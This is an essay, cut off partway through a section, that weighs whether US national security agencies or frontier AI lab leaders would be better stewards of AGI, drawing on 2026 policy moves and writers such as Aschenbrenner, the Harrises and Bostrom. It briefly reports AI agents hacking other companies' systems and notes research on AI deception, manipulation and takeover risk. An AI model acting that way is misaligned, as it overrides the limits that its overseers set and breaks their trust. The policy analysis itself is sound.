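# Whether national security agencies or AI lab leaders would be more trustworthy stewards of AGI

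## The two candidates and what a steward of AGI must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, as do estimates of how far off it is, but several American companies say openly that they are trying to build it. If they succeed, whoever effectively controls AGI's development, security and uses will be its steward, holding that control on behalf of many people who had no part in the decision. The two main candidates in the American debate are the national security establishment (the intelligence agencies, the FBI's national security arm and the Defense Department) and the leaders of the frontier labs, the private companies that develop the most capable AI models.

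A steward of AGI would have to protect the model from theft and keep it under control before deciding what to do with it. An AI model can be stolen because it is a file, a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having to do the years of research behind it, and without any filters the developer put around it. Keeping the model under control depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Engineers do not write the weights by hand. They reward the behavior they want during training and then test whether it holds up in new situations, and sometimes it does not. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which their AI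 agents hacked into other companies' systems.

### The agencies and their overseers

The president commands the agencies through the Director of National Intelligence, the defense secretary and the attorney general. Congress created the intelligence director's post in 2004. The director heads the intelligence community, sets its priorities and has a large say in its budget, but does not run each agency day to day. The CIA, which recruits foreign agents and carries out covert action abroad, reports to the director. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is part of the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) and answers to the defense secretary. The FBI is both a police force and the main domestic intelligence agency, and its director answers to the attorney general. The president nominates the head of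 each agency and the three officials, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them. Jay Clayton, the current intelligence director, took over in August 2026. He had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, according to Eastern Eye.

Several bodies oversee the agencies. The Senate and House intelligence committees receive classified briefings and authorize spending. Inspectors general investigate from the inside. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISC, reviews intelligence surveillance largely in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Ordinary courts are involved less often, because a person under secret surveillance seldom has the proof needed to sue. A committee can cut off a program's money and the FISC can refuse a surveillance order, but the overseers get most of their information about an agency from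 the agency itself.

### The labs and who can overrule their chiefs

The public doesn't elect the chief executives of AI labs, and the means of overruling them differ from company to company. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. An earlier board did so in November 2023, but he returned within days. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no stock in the company, can choose a majority of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI, now part of SpaceX, so no one inside either company can overrule them for long.

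Investors, regulators, state attorneys general and the courts can act as outside checks on the labs. Congress can also summon executives, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to start investigating what the companies have done over the past two years. But no law requires a lab to brief a standing committee on its secret work, as intelligence agencies must.

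### From voluntary review to state ownership

A government could leave the labs alone, take them over, or choose from many arrangements in between. Taking them over is nationalization, the transfer of ownership or command of frontier AI development to the state. Much of what people now call nationalization is soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through contracts, reviews, equity stakes and legal orders while the companies stay in private hands.

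The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the US government could take control of AI labs in stages. In the first stage, visibility, labs report incidents and large computing clusters and submit their models for testing. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over risky deployments, who may use a model, and any release of its weights. In the third, operational integration, labs run classified development streams and depend on defense contracts, and the government directs computing capacity to its own priorities. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. In this account, the process could speed up if a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, officials learn of a major advance too late, the military comes to depend on the technology, or there is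 a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

This is one analyst's forecast, based on a reading of incentives. The main argument for expecting the indirect route is that the government can get most of what it wants without a seizure, which would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

Ownership and control of AI companies can also be separate. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results, without owning shares in those companies. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes putting any public stake in an AI company in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights, which would make the state a part-owner with little or no say over the models.

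### Where the United States stands in late 2026

The central document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. Under it, agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Release to those partners often comes earlier than public release, which some press accounts give as the end of the window. Participation is voluntary, and a separate clause bars interpreting these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous in some other way, such as in biology,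 would not become "covered" on that ground.

Trump had planned to sign a near-identical version of the order on May 21, with a 90-day review window, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had telephoned him to argue that the delay would slow American labs in their competition with China. Two of the three callers run frontier labs, so people subject to the review influenced its terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the version that Trump signed (Fortune, 2026).

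The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. The Cairo Review reports that the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after officials said they had learned of a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned of the problem. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Many details are classified or disputed, and it is unclear who had the authority to decide. Several AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access regardless of the order's terms.

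Serious talk of public ownership began the same month. On June 5, the day he signed a second directive to speed advanced AI to the military and the intelligence agencies, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. In early July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. The motives behind the two proposals also differ, since a company that offers 5 percent may well be trying to protect itself from a plan like Sanders's.

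On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general. It does not mean that anyone has built AGI.) Each company commits to controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nothing else binds the signers to it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing.

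Five days later Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force will coordinate the federal effort on AI and report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027, on the risks, the opportunities and the government's proper role. Clayton is also responsible for plans to respond to threats that AI makes possible (Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). A parallel task force at the Justice Department, made public on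 November 5, has members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division and serves as the contact point for Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

The intelligence chief at the head of AI policy has so far had a coordinating role. The order, the accord and the task force's announced duties don't give the state ownership of any lab or command of its research. On the scale described above, the country is mostly at the stage of visibility, on voluntary terms, though the Fable 5 affair was an improvised step into conditional permission. Defense and intelligence work with the labs is also growing, with some friction. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court.

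The latest pressure for a stronger state role has come from the labs. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that on November 30 Amodei suggested the government should have the power to block training runs or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to write rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. No new law had followed the accord by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the task force met the signers on December 3 and agreed on deadlines of December 31 for an internal team and an outside auditor, and January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies also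 "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

### Five qualities, and the trouble with comparing records

Five qualities matter in any steward of AGI. Security competence is the ability to protect models and research secrets from spies, thieves and insiders. Restraint means using power only within the law and for its stated purpose. For example, a restrained agency doesn't turn a foreign intelligence tool on citizens, and a restrained lab doesn't use its best model for its owner's private ends. Candor is telling overseers and the public the truth, including about failures. Judgment is the ability to assess dangers accurately, especially new ones, and to respond in proportion. Legitimacy is a recognized right to make decisions that bind others.

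A steward can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, so it gave the model only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and later added another 150 organizations. That looks like sound judgment about a new danger, but no voter, court or legislature had given Anthropic the right to decide which banks could patch their systems first. The NSA director's authority under the June order, by contrast, comes from an elected president, but the tests are classified, so the public cannot check the judgment behind them.

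A steward is trusted if people have confidence in it, and trustworthy if it would in fact do the job well and honestly. Opinion polls can measure the first, but judging the second also requires looking at the steward's conduct. The proposals for public equity show how the two can differ. Kalash argues that a limited public stake could give AI companies political cover and social legitimacy, but also warns that a state which owns part of a company may become less willing to investigate it. If both points are right, the stake would make the companies more trusted while giving them less reason to be trustworthy. It might also reduce trust abroad. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared it to the way Americans regard the Chinese firm Huawei.

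The agencies' conduct is much better documented than the labs'. The FBI dates from 1908, the CIA from 1947 and the NSA from 1952, and congressional inquiries, lawsuits, leaks and declassification have exposed much that the agencies meant to keep secret. OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and xAI from 2023, and outsiders know these companies mainly through what they choose to publish, with some help from court filings and departing employees. The accord alone will do little to change this, since the outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The agencies' longer list of proven abuses therefore partly reflects a longer history and a more thorough search, while the labs' shorter list may mean either that they have behaved better or that nobody with subpoena power has looked hard yet. Many of the agencies' successes also stay classified. The labs have never had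 the power to wiretap or arrest anyone, so we don't know how restrained they would be with powers of that kind.

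## The case for national security agencies

People who want the national security establishment to control AGI usually argue from what the technology could do rather than from the agencies' record. They argue that if AGI soon leads to something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, the state must command it for the same reasons that it commands nuclear weapons, however well the companies mean. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund that invests in AI, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essay to alert the American elite to AI, as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet threat.

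### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner expects AGI systems to take over and speed up AI research, producing superintelligence (AI much smarter than any person) by about 2030. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. His examples of what superintelligence could make possible are superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear forces in a first strike. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed make superhuman hacking easier to believe, but his other examples are forecasts about weapons that nobody has built.

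Aschenbrenner next argues that a start-up cannot hold out alone against a state that has made stealing its model's weights a top priority, and that after a theft the developer's own caution would matter little. He thinks real protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed government-grade facilities and physical defense of the data centers, and that a company could not manage most of this without the intelligence agencies. He considers security almost enough by itself to justify a government project. But the agencies could vet a lab's staff, guard its buildings and hunt for spies while the company's board kept deciding what the model was used for. He therefore needs a separate argument for putting the government in charge.

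Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the employees' help because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He has no more faith in company boards, because the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He trusts the government more because it has courts, a constitution, and generals who would refuse illegal orders. These institutions have long restrained the armed forces, which could already seize power if they wanted to. He also argues that nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals. He wants "a sane chain of command" and thinks the government is needed whichever administration is in office.

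If automation lets a chief executive do without employees, it may also let a president do without generals. An officer's refusal protects the public only while the order needs officers to carry it out. The long record of restraint that Aschenbrenner relies on comes from a time when orders did need officers, and his own forecast implies that they would stop needing them.

He also thinks competing companies would handle AGI's dangers badly. Suppose the results of a new system's alignment tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would make them clear, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the last model and is racing ahead. A single national project could decide to use some of its lead to work on safety, but rival labs would each fear that the others would carry on. He considers regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. The coordination problem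 is real, but a government project would also be tempted to hurry, because it would be racing China.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think the army would need to employ the researchers for any of this. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and to enter a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The Defense Department might work with the venture as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress, which knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, would this time fund the work and act as a check, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Later the companies would sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers in the 707 airliner. He concedes that private companies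 would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner is frank about the government's failings. The committee that Washington set up after Einstein's 1939 letter on the atomic bomb gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of waiting, and in 1941 officials ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects a similar muddle this time and is not confident that a government project would be competent. He describes his main claim as a prediction that the state will step in, whether or not anyone wants it to. That prediction is a reason to prepare for government control, but it doesn't show that such control would be a good idea.

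Aschenbrenner's dates for the start of the project run from late 2026 to 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. The labs had not merged by December 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 check of the essay's forecasts, Dubach found the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

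### The Gladstone plan

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, examines how a US project to build superintelligence would run. The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers, and toured data centers with former special forces operators. They conclude that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them.

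Much of Harris and Harris's evidence is testimony from unnamed sources. In an earlier investigation, insiders told them that state-backed thieves were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and that executives at some top labs had shut down researchers' calls for better security. Staff at one lab joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, who had criticized its security in an internal memo, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Harris and Harris also cite public cases, including a Chinese campaign of deceptive emails aimed at OpenAI employees, a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, and hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These cases show that China is trying hard and sometimes succeeds, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights,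 so "almost certainly" depends on how far one trusts the unnamed sources. Harris and Harris also report that most labs had improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation.

Harris and Harris also report that one operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to block, but nobody had thought to do so. Dozens of people in government and the labs also complained to Harris and Harris that company policy teams filter what officials hear. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does.

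The Harrises would have the government slow China's progress, secure the American labs, and only then push research forward. They reject a purely defensive project. Every experienced operator they consulted told them that the project would need a counterintelligence team that works against foreign spies and rival programs from the start, including through offensive operations. This is the strongest reason in either text for involving the intelligence agencies, because a private company could not lawfully do that work. The Harrises admit that such work risks escalation, but they think the United States already runs that risk.

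On command, Harris and Harris are less trusting than Aschenbrenner. They fear lab chiefs, but they also warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and they argue that America's existing checks and balances were not built for superintelligence. Their model is the nuclear chain of command, in which commanders may take some narrowly defined decisions quickly while the rest go up to someone more accountable to voters. They would:

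- have overseers talk directly to the project's researchers, with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems
- stop any team member from using a highly persuasive AI alone, in case it manipulates that person
- give the project the means to halt development after a security breach, a failure of control or a breakdown of oversight

The plan leaves several basic questions open, such as how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and who would oversee the people doing the checking. The nuclear model is also an imperfect fit, because a nuclear commander chooses whether to fire and at what, while the user of an AI system can ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore need some way to validate each instruction.

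Harris and Harris also doubt the government's ability to do the work. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, did not think it would run the project well from day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick bets on people and money. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the state to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. They recommend private background checks over official security clearances, which take too long. The government also could not easily pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending, so private investors would have to stay and earn a return.

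One of the most detailed plans for a national project would put the Department of Energy in charge, rather than a spy agency or the Pentagon, if one department had to oversee it. The department has experience with supercomputers and nuclear nonproliferation. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would be among those in supporting roles.

### Altman, Karp and Ackerman

The idea has had some official support. Harris and Harris note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024. People in the industry have also raised the idea, though their motives vary considerably.

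During a Q&A on X on the weekend of February 28, 2026, Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. He added that he didn't know, and that it seemed unlikely on the current trajectory. OpenAI had just signed a deal with the Pentagon, which Altman admitted was rushed. Fortune (2026) reports that he said he wanted to calm a dispute between the military and Anthropic that had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab. Casey Newton, a host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, understood Altman to oppose nationalization, at least for now. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he made an exception for mass surveillance, which he promised OpenAI would not conduct even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. A lab would find it much harder to keep such a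 promise inside a government project.

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies software to the military and the intelligence agencies, warned a conference in Washington that if AI companies took white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military, the left and the right would unite to nationalize them. Karp had a commercial reason to want the labs to cooperate, because Palantir builds models such as Anthropic's Claude into its defense products and could lose access to them if the government blacklisted a supplier (Gioino, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, 2026). Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that in September he suggested on CNBC that the labs' new enthusiasm for government was an attempt to escape lawsuits, such as those over copyright, and to shore up their finances. If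 he is right about the labs' motives, a lab leader's support for state control is weak evidence that the state would be the better steward.

Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing journalist and long-standing critic of the security state, supports nationalizing AI companies. His book *Reign of Terror* blames the post-9/11 era for destabilizing America. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argued that oligarchs must not be left holding a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers mistook this for a bailout, so three days later he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He also argues that when some AI researchers say their work may kill everyone, people outside the labs cannot tell whether to believe them or suspect a sales pitch before a stock offering.

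Ackerman wants "the people" in control, through a state governed by a revived American left. He objects to the labs embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State, so leaving them under the CIA or the NSA would defeat his purpose. Yet the law he proposes using is the Defense Production Act. In an earlier version of the argument, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (November 2025), he imagined the military taking operational control of data centers, forcing the owners to go to court to get them back. He acknowledged two obstacles. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. He also hoped to redefine national security as the defense of democracy and perhaps convert the surveillance industry to other uses, but admitted he had no full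 program. Until those changes were made, the public would depend on the military to give up what it had taken.

Public ownership can be entirely civilian. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into civilian national laboratories under Congress if they fail financially, and running their data centers like public utilities. Under their proposal, the labs would also stop pursuing AGI and concentrate on useful products.

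### What the case needs to be true

Most of the premises behind the case for the agencies are empirical, including several that nobody can test until the systems exist:

- AI will advance so quickly that ordinary legislation cannot keep up.
- A lead in AI will be decisive, or close to it, in a war.
- The labs cannot keep a determined state out, and the agencies can. The Harrises' interviews bear mainly on the labs' weakness, and the agencies' own record of protecting secrets needs separate evidence.
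- Whoever commands the system can control it. A chain of command is useless over an AI that does not obey, and Dubach thinks research on deceptive behavior in AI models has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism here.
- The government can supervise the work without slowing it badly or driving away the researchers.
- The checks on the state will still work once the state has superintelligence, and will work better than the checks on a company.
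- Lighter measures, such as compulsory testing or government help with security, will not be enough.

The case also rests on moral premises. One is that an elected government has a better right than a company to command a decisive weapon. Another is that Americans should accept some added risk of abuse at home in return for a lower risk that a foreign power steals AGI. Evidence can show how large each risk is, but people who agree on the size of the risks may still disagree about whether to accept that trade.

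These arguments, if accepted, support state command, but a civilian department could exercise it. The case for choosing the security agencies also depends on the empirical claim that guarding and using superintelligence is mainly intelligence and military work. Harris and Harris come closest to defending that claim when they insist on offensive operations, but even they would give the project to the Department of Energy.

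## The case for private labs under ordinary law

People who want AGI to stay with private companies argue that a company is easier to restrain than a state, because courts, regulators, customers, rivals and its own staff can all push back, whereas a secret government project would answer mainly to the people running it. They rarely claim that lab leaders are especially virtuous. Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026) bluntly expresses more trust in private companies with strong AI than in the government, whichever administration is in power.

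### Thierer and the libertarians

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made the argument at length in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He was responding to Sanders's plan and to reports that officials were discussing equity stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he treats a partial stake and an outright takeover as versions of the same mistake. In his view, markets discover what works because many firms try different things, and some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. A state that owned AI companies, he argues, would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and the firms would then put their effort into pleasing officials.

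Thierer's evidence is strongest on this politicization. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of airline regulation, observed that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. He found his own agency so captured that he helped abolish it. Thierer expects officials with a stake in AI companies to pressure them over their models' answers, much as the current chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked.

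These cases show that officials do use ownership and licensing for political ends. But they come from steel, airlines and broadcasting, where a mistake costs money or limits what people can hear. Thierer admires an economy in which entrepreneurs are free to fail and try again, which works only if everyone survives the failures. He also has no real answer to Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. He wants to meet foreign competition with a more dynamic private sector, but developing AI faster is little help if a foreign spy service copies a lab's weights.

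Other libertarians start from surveillance. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* draws on Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's secrets in 2013, and on the "cypherpunks", activists who promote encryption as a defense against the state. They argue that citizens cannot assume a government will follow its own rules and therefore need technology that makes abuse impossible. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, told Persuasion that AI makes this more urgent. Expense used to restrain the agencies along with the law, because following an ordinary family took far more of analysts' time than the information was worth. Millions of AI agents could do that work for almost nothing, which would remove the restraint without any change in the law.

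This is a good reason to fear a state with AGI, but a weaker reason to trust a lab with it. *Reason* concludes that nobody should rely indefinitely on any person, company or government body to protect liberty, and it names Altman, Amodei and Musk alongside Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Snowden advises developers to leave no "head that the state can point a gun at". A lab with one chief executive and a few enormous data centers is an easy target by that standard.

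### How far the checks reach

A company cannot imprison, tax or conscript anyone. Brown (2026), in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, adds that a company, unlike a government, cannot forbid everyone else to try a new use of AI or order all developers to let their models be used for mass surveillance. However, the labs also sell to the government. According to Reason, OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes", so the state could use it to coerce people. The state can also give the labs orders, as it did in the Fable 5 affair. Anthropic responded by suspending access to Fable 5 and another model for all users, according to Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*.

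Courts are a more solid check. People who think a lab has harmed them can sue it, and so can the states. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had cultivated emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A lab can also sue the government, and a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that calling the seizure of half a company's stock a tax would not get around the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. But the clause protects shareholders rather than the public, and a government could still pay the compensation or pressure the firms into giving up control.

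Lawsuits come after the harm. The prospect of damages can make a company careful in advance, but only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, the victims might never trace the disease to the model, and their losses would exceed the developer's entire value. Liability therefore works better against common harms that a victim can prove than against the disasters that make AGI's stewardship matter so much. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would weaken even this check by giving labs that joined a system of private governance a safe harbor, meaning protection from some kinds of liability. The public would then depend on the private overseers being strict.

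One argument for private labs is that their customers can leave. The technology writer Greg Beato told Undark (2025) that companies cannot decide the future alone, since they need their customers' consent. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) gives the example of Facebook. In the 2010s politicians thought its dominance would last unless Washington intervened, but then teenagers lost interest. Yet Mark Zuckerberg still controls its parent company, Meta, and could still call the president to argue against the May order. A product's owner may therefore keep his power even after users leave. Customers also have little reason to punish a lab for risks that fall on other people, and they cannot put pressure on a lab over a model it keeps for its own research.

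Rivals can push a lab toward safety in some ways that customers cannot. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists ways competition could improve safety. Labs might examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer products where buyers can tell the difference. But competition can also make labs cut corners, and Forethought leaves open which effect would be stronger. Bostrom (2025) favors private development but concedes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if one company gives up a harmful but profitable product, another may offer it instead.

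By autumn 2026 the lab leaders were describing this problem themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the position after Amodei and others called for a slower pace: each lab can slow its own work but not the work of the others. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic alone had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August, by one estimate the paper cites, and waiting is expensive for a company with such commitments. Competition therefore limits both how much power any one lab leader has and how cautious that leader can be.

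Employees act as a check on a lab because they can notice a danger before any customer or judge, and a lab that loses its best researchers may fall behind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, stayed but publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Lab staff can speak out more freely than officials on a classified project, who could go to prison for taking its secrets to the press.

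Still, neither man's warning stopped a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the power to warn from the power to stop, and find that outside evaluators at most labs also can only warn. They want the labs to name publicly who can halt a system, and to say whether that person has ever done so or tested the power. A resignation hurts a company only while it needs the person who resigns. Automation could therefore weaken this check in a lab, as it could weaken an officer's refusal in a government project. It would also leave fewer people close enough to the work to notice a problem.

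The best reason to keep the labs private may be that regulators can check them. In Bostrom's model, AGI companies sell shares around the world and operate under rules set by the host government. The government can block a dangerous product, or halt development until a company meets safety and security standards, but it does not run the research. A risky step then requires a company willing to take it and a government that does not forbid it, while in a state project the government can decide alone. Bostrom recalls that even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt's death.

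Huddleston and DeHaven warn that government equity would make company and regulator less separate. After the Treasury became the controlling shareholder of General Motors in the 2009 bailout, politicians lobbied over which dealerships and plants would close. That separation is therefore worth protecting, but it helps only if the regulator has the power to refuse and uses it. Under the June order, a lab can decline to submit its model.

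### Knowledge of alignment

Some AI safety writers prefer the labs because, they say, labs employ many of the people who understand alignment and worry about it, while officials talk mostly about staying ahead of China. A government project might therefore have better security but worse judgment about the system it was protecting. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* warns against pauses that bind only private labs, since a misaligned military AGI would be no safer than a corporate one and state programs have less oversight. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who expected government limits on publishing to drive a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere.

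AI companies have more expertise than governments, and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that governments would find it very difficult to match them, according to openparliament.ca. But his explanation is awkward for the labs' defenders. He said the companies can pay much higher salaries because investors expect them to build AGI, automate people's jobs and make trillions of dollars. He recommends holding the companies more accountable and regulating them more seriously.

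Aschenbrenner's government project would also bring in the labs' own researchers, so the argument from expertise counts most against a government that tried to start from nothing or treated its recruits so badly that they left. Concern for alignment is harder to transfer than expertise, and it may not last in a company either. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI and promised to be different, and argue that market incentives then co-opted both labs. The labs could also know more than the government and still not know enough. Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

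### Nobody elected them

Even if every check on private labs worked, the public would not have chosen the people who run them. Kalash describes a legitimacy crisis in which AI companies ask societies to trust them with systems that may shape schools, courts and national security. The constitutional limits on searches, censorship and punishment without due process bind the government but mostly not companies. A lab can set terms that let it inspect users' conversations without a warrant or close an account without a hearing. Today a user who objects can try another company. If people came to need AGI to work, study or defend themselves, and only two or three labs offered it, the labs' decisions would have much the same force as a government's, but the labs would owe the public few of a government's duties.

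Brown accepts that the average person would have no control over AI under either arrangement, but thinks a company without legal power to compel people is less dangerous. This argument is persuasive for companies as they are now, but less so for a company with a superintelligence, which might not need legal power.

Bostrom replies that a national project would be unrepresentative too, because about 96 percent of the world's people are not American. He compares it with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project in which all Americans had equal stakes would score about 0.96 worldwide. Global stock ownership is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. But Americans could vote out the government that ran the project, while shareholders vote in proportion to their wealth. Some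 shareholders would have even less say, because Bostrom's own illustration includes founder shares with a thousand times the votes of ordinary ones.

### Light regulation and strict regulation

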